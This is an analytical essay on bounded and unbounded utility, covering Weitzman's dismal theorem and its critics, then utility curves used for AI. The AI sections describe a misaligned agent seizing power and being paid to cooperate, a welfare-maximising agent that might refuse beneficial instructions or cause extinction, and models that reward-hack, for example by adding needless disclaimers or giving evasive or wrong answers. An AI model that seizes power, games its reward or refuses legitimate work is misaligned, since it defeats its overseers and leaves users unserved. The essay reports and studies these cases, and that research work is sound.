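Under risk, the size of the worst loss also matters. Suppose someone can have 100 units of consumption for certain, or take a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of 121 units and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. With square-root utility, the certain amount is worth 10 and the gamble 10.89, so they should gamble. With logarithmic utility, having nothing is worth minus infinity, so the gamble is too, and it would be even if the chance of ending up with nothing were one in a billion and the prize were everything on Earth. This difference in utility at zero consumption comes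 up in the dispute over the dismal theorem, a result about catastrophic climate risk, and is relevant to the Inada Reward Transformation, a way of reshaping rewards for language models.

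## Utility without a floor: the dispute over catastrophic climate risk

Some utility functions set no limit on how bad an outcome can be. This rarely matters for everyday choices, but *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that it can undermine the standard cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* combines CRRA utility, whose marginal utility is c^(−γ), with uncertainty about the worst outcomes, and implies that people today should give up an unlimited amount of consumption for a little guaranteed consumption in the future. Most critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the assumptions hold at the extremes, which produce the result.

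### A one-in-a-million chance of ruin

Suppose γ is 2, so that utility is −1/c, and normal consumption is 1. Normal utility is then −1, and halving consumption lowers it to −2, a loss of one unit. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance of consumption falling to one millionth, utility would fall to −1,000,000 in that case. The average loss would be 0.999999 units, so this risk is about as bad as halving consumption for certain.

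With utility √c, the same disaster lowers utility from 1 to 0.001. The average loss is less than one millionth of a unit, so removing the risk is worth only about two millionths of consumption.

The average loss of utility can also be infinite. Suppose consumption is now 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of falling to a tenth, a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling to a hundredth, and so on without end. These chances add up to only 11 per cent. With utility −1/c, they add 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on to the average loss, so it grows without limit. With utility √c, the average loss stays below 0.11.

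### How the price becomes infinite

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting climate damage. The theorem concerns how much people today would give up for one small, guaranteed unit of extra consumption in the future. That unit adds C^(−γ) to future utility, while a unit today is worth 1, so

price = β × the average of C^(−γ)

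where β is the discount factor. The average gives great weight to futures in which people are poor, because an extra unit helps them most.

The next step is to write Y for ln C, which turns C^(−γ) into e^(−γY). If γ is 2, marginal utility rises about sevenfold each time Y falls by one. If Y follows a normal distribution with known mean m and standard deviation s, the price is finite:

β × exp(−γm + γ²s²/2)

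But nobody knows s, so Weitzman supposes that people estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior belief proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values of s unlikely without ruling them out. They then have to average over every value of s that is still possible. This turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

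The table shows why that matters, using γ = 2, a mean of 0, a scale of 1 and a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Densities, which show how likely each outcome is, are given as fractions of their peak value.

| ln C | Marginal utility | Normal density | Marginal utility × normal density | Student-t density | Marginal utility × Student-t density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 55 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.16 | 8.6 |
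| −5 | 22,000 | 0.000004 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 22 |
| −10 | 485 million | 2 × 10^−22 | 9 × 10^−14 | 2 × 10^−6 | 910 |
| −20 | 2 × 10^17 | 10^−87 | 3 × 10^−70 | 10^−9 | 320 million |

The products soon become negligible with the normal distribution, so the average is finite, but with the Student-t they eventually grow without limit, which makes the price infinite. With more observations, this growth starts further into the tail, but no finite number of observations prevents it. Discounting doesn't help either, because an infinite price multiplied by any β above zero is still infinite.

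The result holds for every γ above zero, including the square-root case, because it depends on the slope of the utility curve near zero, not on the total loss. So an infinite price for the first guaranteed unit doesn't always mean the catastrophe itself is infinitely bad.

### Weitzman's floor

Weitzman didn't conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. To get a finite answer, he included in his model a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derived D from the *value of a statistical life*, which measures how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If people will each pay $500 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, for example, the value is $5 million.

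Let λ be this value as a multiple of a person's consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is D = 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman takes λ to be roughly 100 for an individual life, which puts the floor at about 1 per cent of today's consumption. For civilisation, λ would presumably be much larger. A society facing a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid it if λ is 1,000, and 33 per cent if λ is 100.

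Weitzman gives the same reply to anyone who proposes to bound the loss. A bound easily removes the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on where the bound is, and nobody knows where to put it. Weitzman calls the floor ad hoc and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

Climate models contain a similar problem. Most multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the rise in temperature and a is a constant. Weitzman thought economists used this equation mainly because they were comfortable with it. He preferred exp(−aT²). If both equations give a 3 per cent loss at 2°C, the first leaves 24 per cent of consumption at 20°C and the second leaves 5 per cent, but data from mild warming can hardly be used to choose between them.

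### Is the tail fat enough?

The theorem builds on *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001), which showed that small changes in the distribution or in prior information can determine whether expected CRRA utility exists. If log consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every γ, but it can become infinite for every γ except 1 if people have to learn the mean and variance from data. γ = 1 is an exception because utility is then ln C, which can have a finite average even when its tails are fat.

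One response is to assume a different probability distribution. In *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) show that expected utility always exists under a flexible class called semi-nonparametric distributions. Assuming such a distribution makes the model solvable, but doesn't show that real catastrophes follow it.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only if the uncertain variable is unbounded and marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Both must grow fast enough relative to how quickly the probabilities shrink. If the chance of consumption falling below c is proportional to c^a, expected marginal utility is finite whenever γ is less than a. Weitzman's tail is much fatter because it applies to the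 logarithm of consumption, so the chance of ruin shrinks more slowly than any power of c.

Nordhaus estimated a from economic disasters, including falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, so a γ of 2 gives a finite answer. This is some evidence against the theorem's assumptions, but the lowest estimates leave little margin. The data also come from wars, revolutions and commodity slumps that most of the population survived, and Weitzman argued that people can learn little from such experience about much worse events.

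They also disagreed about the risk of extreme warming. Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at roughly 5 per cent and above 20°C at 1 per cent, though he called these figures extremely crude. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the extreme percentiles of 22 studies instead of combining their distributions, and used ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. But an upper limit on temperature puts a limit on the loss only if people can still consume something at that temperature.

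In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick (2012) objects instead that ln C is a poor approximation to the percentage change in consumption when the change is large. That is true, but Weitzman's model doesn't rely on this approximation, because it defines Y as ln C, so C equals e^Y exactly. McKitrick's replacement doesn't avoid the infinity, because it treats every loss from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, and with γ = 2 the average of 1/C² over that range is infinite.

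### The price of the first unit and the size of the policy

People should set aside only a limited amount for the future, even when the first guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable. Suppose future consumption is normally 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of being zero. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the first guaranteed unit is infinitely valuable. But once people have set aside a little, consumption is above zero even in the worst future, so marginal utility there is finite. The best plan is to transfer only about 0.6 per cent of today's consumption.

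John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, used this argument to dismiss the theorem. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that the argument requires a safe way to transfer consumption to the future. Cutting emissions does not guarantee a safe transfer, because it changes the chances of disaster without necessarily removing the worst cases.

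Millner works out when the infinity remains. Suppose damage grows with the square of temperature, and the probability density of very high temperatures falls with the inverse square. Expected welfare is then finite only if γ is below 1.5. If every affordable policy leaves a tail that fat, willingness to pay is unlimited in total, not just for the first unit. Millner grants that physical limits may rule out such temperatures at any given date, but notes that consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. Millner's reply to Horowitz, Lange and Karp seems right, though it makes the theorem depend on what policies can achieve, which Weitzman's model leaves out.

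### Curves that stop falling

The other response is to change the utility function. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, prove that expected utility is finite for every possible distribution only if utility is bounded. A finite price for the first guaranteed unit needs a condition on the curve's slope near zero as well. They recommend "Pareto utility":

U(x) = 1 − (λ/(x + λ))^k

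Here x is consumption, and λ and k are positive constants (this λ is unrelated to Weitzman's). Utility starts at 0 and never exceeds 1. The curve amounts to a CRRA function with a constant added to consumption, which keeps its argument above zero. Millner suggests a function of the same kind, called HARA.

Ikefuji and colleagues put their utility function into a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model and compared normal with Student-t shocks. At a moderate level of uncertainty, the best policy cut emissions by 9.1 per cent in the first decade under both distributions. With CRRA utility, the model has no solution under Student-t shocks.

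More uncertainty also led to slightly less abatement in the first decade, because people invested more in capital as a precaution. This does not necessarily contradict Weitzman's case for caution, because the random shock in this model multiplies all output, and cutting emissions does not narrow its spread. The results show that a bounded curve can give stable answers, but they are weak evidence about how much abatement fat-tailed climate risk justifies.

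A bounded utility curve still implies a specific, finite loss from catastrophe. Ikefuji and colleagues chose λ so that their curve would resemble CRRA utility near today's consumption. With their settings, the utility lost when all consumption in a period disappears equals 8.5 periods' worth of normal consumption, valued at today's marginal utility. That figure follows from the curvature and the match at ordinary consumption. A different bounded curve could fit ordinary choices almost as well and give a very different figure.

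Millner's function has the same sensitivity. In one example with fat-tailed risk, changing the added constant from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it further makes little difference. Weitzman was therefore right that where the bound is set can matter enormously, but wrong to suggest that every reasonable bound leaves an uncomfortably large number.

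### A judgement about catastrophe or a property of the curve?

Even if someone believes that the end of civilisation would be infinitely bad, CRRA utility doesn't express that belief very well. Take someone who normally lives on $10,000 a year. Nobody could survive on a millionth of that, which is one cent a year, or on a billionth, which is a thousandth of a cent. Yet with utility −1/c, the fall from one cent to a thousandth of a cent lowers utility about a thousand times as much as the fall from $10,000 to one cent. The infinity comes from adding up differences between levels of consumption at which everyone would already be dead.

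Nordhaus objects that a CRRA utility function with γ above 1 implies we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, however small the chance of impact. Societies don't behave this way, though that alone doesn't show they are right.

The unlimited part of the loss therefore looks like a side effect of a convenient equation. Weitzman introduces CRRA as the "standard familiar" form and later calls a version of it analytically convenient. The theorem also holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero, but that too is an assumption about levels of consumption at which nobody has ever made a choice.

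Even without the infinity, how large the finite loss should be is a moral question. Millner points out that a society's total utility can be unbounded even if each person's is bounded, provided that the population includes people with more and more extreme aversion to risk. Millner also notes that a catastrophe that reduces consumption to almost nothing would kill people, whereas Weitzman's model in effect tracks the average utility of whoever is alive. Millner prefers to add up how far each living person's utility exceeds a fixed critical level. This reduces the weight of catastrophes, but someone has to choose and defend the critical level.

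### Exponential utility for AI agents

In AI, the main recent proposal limits the top of the curve. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends training AI agents to have *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA) over their own wealth w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Its running example sets α at 0.01 per dollar. Utility can't exceed 1, so controlling the universe is worth barely more to the agent than $1,000. Suppose a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers didn't intend, has a 50 per cent chance of seizing power and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks humans are 51 per cent likely to keep a promise to pay it, offering about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. At the same odds, an agent with linear utility would want most of the universe in return for cooperating.

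Forethought prefers CARA to CRRA because a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its existing wealth or on unrelated risks. Trainers can therefore identify the right choice without knowing what the agent owns or expects to receive. This is partly a matter of convenience, but it is relevant because training depends on rewarding the right choices. Forethought concedes that CARA preferences seem unwise, but recommends them for the behaviour they produce.

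If the agent can't fall below zero wealth, its utility is bounded on both sides, and ruin lowers it by at most one unit. But tiny chances of ruin can still dominate its decisions, because large gains add so little utility. With α at 0.01, the agent would take a certain $1,400 over a gamble that pays a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing. A CRRA agent with γ of 1 or more and no other wealth would take even a certain cent over the same gamble.

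CARA utility has no lower bound when wealth can fall below zero. The agent would refuse any gamble with a one-in-20,000 chance of losing $1,000, however much it stood to win otherwise. If its potential debts were unlimited and their distribution had a fat tail, its expected utility would be minus infinity. This is Weitzman's calculation with wealth in place of ln C.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four language models towards this curve, also with α at 0.01. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if it had the description in front of it. One test question offers two gambles:

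- an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 per cent chance of losing $70,000
- a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 per cent chance of losing $70,000

The curve favours the first, because both gains are so close to the ceiling that only the chance of loss matters.

When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained directly on the benchmark did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its degree of risk aversion.

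One of the character descriptions used in training also describes the model as not timid and unwilling to give up a plainly good bet to avoid a tiny chance of loss. Most people would find this reasonable, but the formula, also used in training, requires the model to give up such a bet when the possible loss is large enough.

The proposal is meant for high stakes, but developers can train only on small gambles, so they need the caution to carry over to situations where an AI has a chance of seizing power. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether it does in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Forethought describes the results as substantial but imperfect generalisation from low stakes to astronomically high ones.

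Forethought also discusses an agent that cares about human welfare and turns money into welfare at a constant rate. Such an agent would be risk-averse about welfare too, and welfare could fall far below zero. The agent might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly because it added a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse.

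Paying the agent reduces this problem, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less bad. If it is more than 50 per cent confident that it could do so, it will follow instructions that double the risk of catastrophe, and at 90 per cent confidence it will accept a tenfold increase. But an instruction could multiply a very low risk by 1,000, and the agent would need to be more than 99.9 per cent confident to follow it. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare unless rules, laws and human instructions constrain that goal.

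## The Inada Reward Transformation for language models

Developers can also use a utility curve to reshape the scores on which they train a chatbot. In January 2025, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and the London School of Economics proposed such a curve in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* and named it after the Inada conditions. They wanted to improve RLHF that uses several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Developers usually add these models' scores together, sometimes with weights.

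In a workshop version with the same title, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone in a county jail who asks about common escape methods. One answer recommends destroying the building along with "all the awful people in there". The other mentions broken windows and warns of harm. Both answers are helpful enough, and their total scores are equal even though the first is dangerously harmful.

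The paper identifies two faults in summing scores across goals. Slightly positive scores on some goals can offset a very low score on another. A sum also rewards improvement on a goal that is already satisfactory as much as the same improvement on one that is failing.

### The formula

The *Inada Reward Transformation* (IRT) changes each score before the developer adds them up. For a score r,

IRT(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1]/(1 − γ) if r > τ

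IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the lowest satisfactory score. The penalty β sets how much the transformed reward falls for each point below the threshold, and γ sets how quickly the curve flattens above it. The upper line is CRRA utility, shifted to equal zero at the threshold. When γ is 1, it becomes ln(r − τ + 1).

The researchers prefer the settings γ = 1, β = 2 and τ = 0, which turn a reward r into ln(r + 1) when it is above zero and 2r when it is below. They transform only the harmlessness score and add the helpfulness score unchanged. Raising harmlessness from −3 to −2 then adds 2 to the total, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.18.

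Because training maximises an average over many attempts, the transformation also favours consistency. A model whose answers score 3 and −3 equally often has the same average harmlessness as a model that always scores 0. After the transformation, the first model's average falls to −2.3, while the second's stays at 0.

### What remains of the Inada conditions

Above the threshold, the curve meets every Inada condition except the infinite slope at zero, which economists wanted because it produces interior solutions. Below the threshold, the function is a straight line. At the chosen settings, the function's slope is never more than 2.

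A pure CRRA curve would not have worked here because reward models often produce negative scores, which have no logarithm. The straight line handles those scores, and the "+1" in the formula keeps the curve away from the steep part of the logarithm. Without an infinite slope, though, nothing guarantees that each goal gets some attention. If a model can always gain a point of helpfulness by giving up less than half a point of harmlessness, the transformed total rewards it for doing so without limit.

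The straight line also fixes only part of the first fault. If a developer transforms both scores at these settings, an answer that scores −6 and 0 gets a total of −12, and so does an answer that scores −3 and −3. One extreme failure still counts the same as two moderate ones, as in a plain sum.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that CRRA utility pushes low values towards minus infinity, "as dictated by the Inada conditions", and the 2026 version repeats this claim. However, the conditions restrict only the slope of the utility function. The square root, for example, satisfies them and has a utility of zero at zero. The paper also presents the conditions as assumptions about utility, but cites Uzawa's 1961 growth model, where they applied to production functions.

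The slope drops abruptly from 2 to 1 at the threshold. The Inada conditions don't require this kink. It looks more like *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. Loss aversion describes how people behave, which doesn't settle whether a chatbot's objective should have it. The paper doesn't use loss aversion to justify the kink.

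### The experiment

The researchers used Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A version that had not undergone reinforcement learning served as both the chatbot and the starting point for the two reward models. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, in which each example is a conversation with two possible final replies and a person's choice between them. The researchers trained the reward models on half of the training data and took the prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half of the helpfulness data. Reinforcement learning included the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

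The researchers trained one baseline on the plain sum of the two scores. They then tried 24 combinations of two curvatures, three penalties and four thresholds for the transformed harmlessness score, and picked the one with the best average win rate on a separate set of questions. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the chosen model's answers with the baseline's on about 2,000 test questions for each goal.

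| | Transformed model wins | Baseline wins | Tie | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 34% | 11% | 55% | 75% |
| Helpfulness | 42% | 39% | 19% | 52% |

The last two columns come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them. The paper says the judge preferred the transformed model 75 per cent of the time, but that figure excludes ties, which made up more than half of all comparisons. The judge's instructions for harmlessness end with a sample verdict of a tie, which may have encouraged ties.

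In one sample, a user asked for hot dog toppings. The baseline model replied with pleasantries, a smiley face and a long explanation that it was not a doctor, while the model trained on transformed rewards suggested onions and garlic powder. The baseline had learned to produce text that its reward models scored highly but that wasn't useful, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Any change that made training less prone to reward hacking could have beaten this baseline.

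Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the settings and that they tested only a small model. They also say developers need better ways to choose the threshold, and that nobody has yet studied how the transformation interacts with other defences against reward hacking.

### Taking the formula apart

The researchers removed the curvature (γ = 0) and the extra penalty (β = 1) one at a time to see which mattered. The last column averages the two preference rates, which count each tie as half a win.

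| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average win rate | Average with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.635 | 0.565 |
| No curvature | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.58 |
| No extra penalty | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.475 | 0.42 |

Removing the curvature barely changes the average win rate, and the version without it scores slightly higher when ties count as half a win. So the part of the formula that comes from the theory of diminishing returns has almost no measurable effect. The penalty seems to matter a great deal, but it is only a larger weight on harmlessness when the score is below zero.

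In the last row, the model with the reduced penalty evaded questions so often that it lost 93 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. This is also strange, because a smaller penalty makes harmlessness count for less and should make the model bolder. In the appendix, with no curvature and a threshold of zero, raising the penalty from 2 to 3 cut the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25, although a larger penalty should make harmlessness count for more.

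Reward hacking might explain the second result, since optimizing harder for a flawed harmlessness score could produce text that the reward model rates highly and the judge does not. Alternatively, training runs might differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the formula.

The appendix happens to contain a test of that possibility. When γ is 0 and β is 1, the transformation only subtracts τ from every score. Each answer gets the same bonus or deduction, so the gaps between answers stay the same and so does the best possible model. The researchers ran five such settings with a threshold other than zero, some on harmlessness and some on helpfulness:

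| Change to every answer's score | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to harmlessness | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Add 1 to harmlessness | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Subtract 5 from harmlessness | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Add 5 to helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Add 3 to helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Adding 3 to every helpfulness score produced exactly the same win rates as the headline result. All five versions also beat the baseline on the average of the two win rates, which suggests the baseline run was poor.

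A constant can still affect training, because the algorithm learns to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with its prediction, and a large constant makes the early predictions worse. The differences between the five runs may therefore not be pure chance, but they can't come from any change in what the objective rewards. The paper's standard errors, about 0.01, are about what one would expect from sampling 2,000 test questions, and they apparently leave out variation between training runs. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence for the utility curve. Repeating each setting several times would help, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

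### Where zero is

The curve's threshold would be a problem even if the curve worked well in training, because the reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score would fit the human choices equally well.

A plain sum ranks answers the same way after such a shift, but the transformed sum may not. Suppose answer X is helpful but rather harmful, and answer Y is mediocre on both counts:

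| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Plain sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.69 |
| X with 3 added to harmlessness | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y with 3 added to harmlessness | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.61 |

Under the transformation, Y ranks above X before the shift and below X after it, even though the answers and the raters' opinions of them have not changed.

Developers could avoid this by normalising the scores first, for instance by setting the average answer's score to zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe no such step in the method or the appendices. Their search over thresholds offers some protection, because moving τ from 0 to 3 would undo the shift in the example. But they tried only thresholds of −10, −1, 0 and 5, and a single threshold cannot correct a shift that differs between questions. A reward model might rank the answers to each question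 perfectly but score all answers to medical questions low and all answers about baking high, so that the penalty applies to good medical advice and misses bad baking advice.

The curve's economic meaning also depends on what zero means. CRRA utility treats a doubling of consumption the same way at every level, which makes sense because zero consumption means having nothing. A harmlessness score has no such zero, so a response that scores 4 isn't twice as harmless as one that scores 2.

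*Focal Reward* (2026) proves a related result for a different kind of reward, in which a judge scores an answer on several written criteria. Diminishing returns depend on how close each criterion already is to being fully met. Differences between pairs of answers do not show this, so the method also uses the absolute scores.

### A curve derived from a stated goal

An earlier transformation avoids the zero-point problem. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) first defines its goal as a model that produces "good" answers, meaning answers that people would prefer to a reference answer to the same question. For harmlessness, the reference might be "I can't answer that".

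The formula then follows in three steps. First, under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores, the probability that an answer is good is

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r_ref is the reference answer's score. Second, when training combines a reward u with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(u/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. Third, the researchers want answers to become more likely in line with their probability of being good. Setting u to the logarithm of that probability achieves this:

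u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

To combine several goals, they add the transformed scores. If the judgements about the goals are independent of each other once the question and answer are fixed, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every goal.

Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two goals, and another has a 45 per cent chance on one and a 99 per cent chance on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, but the transformed total favours the first answer because its chance of being good on both goals is 81 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the second.

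Shifting every score by the same amount has no effect, because the reference score shifts too. In the example of X and Y, with references of zero on both goals, the transformed totals are −3.06 and −0.63. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score, including the reference answer's, leaves both totals unchanged.

Wang and colleagues call a fixed reference such as zero "fundamentally not meaningful" for the same reason. When they tested a fixed reference, it did worse than the untransformed reward. Chirag Nagpal co-wrote both their paper and the Inada paper. The Inada paper cites the earlier work but seems to present an empirically chosen threshold as more principled and scalable than one that depends on the question.

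Their experiments used the same Anthropic data with a small version of PaLM 2, another Google model. They compared their method with weighted sums at nine different weights and reported the best, whereas the Inada study used only equal weights. The transformed reward did better and also reduced two tricks that models had learned from the raw reward: answering in lists and telling people to consult a professional.

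Some of the improvement came without reinforcement learning. The researchers drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and chose the one with the highest total. Using the transformed total again gave better answers. This result is better evidence for the curve itself than anything in the Inada study, because unstable training cannot explain it. However, the test counted an answer as a success only if it was above the median on both goals, which is close to what the formula aims for.

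Even with the derivation, choosing the reference answer takes judgement, and lowering the reference for one goal makes training concentrate on the other. Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers when training for helpfulness alone, but lowered it to the 75th when they combined helpfulness with harmlessness, for which they used the median. A developer can at least read the reference answer and argue about whether it is good enough.

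### Curves that keep training stable

A curve can also help for reasons unrelated to diminishing value. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. They argue that very large rewards destabilise the *critic*, the part of some training algorithms that learns to predict future reward.

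On Gemma2-2B, training on raw scores produced a model that won only 0.1 per cent of comparisons with its own starting point on a standard benchmark that adjusts for length. Training with the sigmoid raised this to 70.8 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent for the log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues. Simple rescaling, which used the highest and lowest scores seen so far and no deliberate curve, reached 67 per cent.

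Several other findings suggest that most of the benefit was stability. The benefit was smaller with a training algorithm that has no critic, and hardly visible on Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse when trained on raw scores. Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training and mostly kept the model from getting worse afterwards.

The three curves give very different incentives for harmful answers. Here is how much each adds for a one-point improvement, with scores measured from the threshold or the reference:

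| Improvement | Inada transformation | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The sigmoid barely increases the reward when a terrible answer becomes slightly less terrible. This may be harmless when the model starts near the reference and rarely produces such answers, but it is a poor way to represent the importance of avoiding serious harm. The log-sigmoid and the Inada transformation are both straight or nearly straight for low scores and flatten for high ones, but the log-sigmoid flattens much sooner.

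### Limits, vetoes and moving weights

Developers can also limit the scores instead of transforming them. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the point beyond which higher scores no longer accompany better answers. They trained GPT-2, an old and small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using one score for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They measured quality with separate metrics and found that it first rose with each score and then fell. They called the turning points *proxy points* and trained the model to reach them without going past. During training, the algorithm adjusted the weight on each score to keep that score near its proxy point.

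A proxy point is the score past which a higher score is no longer evidence of a better answer. It looks like satiation but has a different justification, because better answers may still be just as valuable as before. This is a descriptive claim that can be tested by checking quality directly, as Moskovitz and colleagues did. These checks cost money. The right limit for one score also depends on the other scores, because they are correlated.

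*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum levels for secondary goals instead. It assumes the scores come from Bradley-Terry comparisons, so a minimum has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point.

Much recent work uses *rubrics*, lists of written criteria that a judge model checks one by one. A criterion such as "gives the correct dose" has a natural zero, because the answer either meets it or doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues against weighted sums because success on minor criteria can make up for failure on essential ones. Its reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by zero if the answer breaks any rule against gaming the judge.

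Unlike the Inada transformation, a veto of this kind rules out compensation entirely. But it scores every vetoed answer zero, so training gets no signal that an answer narrowly failing one essential criterion is closer to acceptable than one failing them all.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria that an answer has to meet together. Meeting only one criterion in a group earns almost nothing, and meeting the last one earns the group's full weight. This is the reverse of diminishing returns, and it is clearly right for some tasks. For example, a mostly complete safety procedure may be worth little if it lacks the step that prevents the accident.

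Other researchers change the weights as training proceeds. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, format and length. With fixed equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. The paper's method shifts weight from goals that are nearly met to those that lag. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it achieved an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent across three benchmarks, compared with 37.5 per cent for fixed weights. The method produces much of the effect of satiation without requiring designers to choose a curve, but its weights depend on the model's average performance, so they are the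 same for harmful and harmless answers in a batch.

Curves also remain common. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines one that replaces each verdict with the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. Judges are often so confident that nearly all these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the curve then does little more than count passes. The paper proposes clipping the scores around two centres instead.

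### Which parts someone could defend

Satiation is easy to defend for harmlessness. Once an answer about hot dogs is harmless, a medical disclaimer does not make it better, and an objective that keeps rewarding extra harmlessness will produce disclaimers. Whether helpfulness satiates depends on the task. A recipe can be good enough, but the last correction to a computer program may be what makes it run. The researchers transformed only the harmlessness score, so they did not have to claim that helpfulness has diminishing returns, although they don't give this as their reason.

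Most people would accept that preventing a dangerous answer matters more than improving a safe one. But a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't measure danger directly. A very low score means that people would almost always choose a different answer, which could be true of an obviously rude one. An answer with a subtle and deadly mistake might divide the raters and score close to average. Doubling the penalty on low scores would then punish the rude answer more than the dangerous one.

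A developer who wants to express urgency therefore needs a measure of severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, describes a reward that favours helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. Any dispute over the severity ratings or the size of the penalty would be about harm.

The particular numbers and curve in the Inada transformation are much harder to justify. The threshold of zero has no fixed meaning, the penalty of 2 was the best of three candidates in a search, and the logarithm came from a convenient family of curves and made little difference to the results. A different concave curve with a kink would express the same two values equally well.

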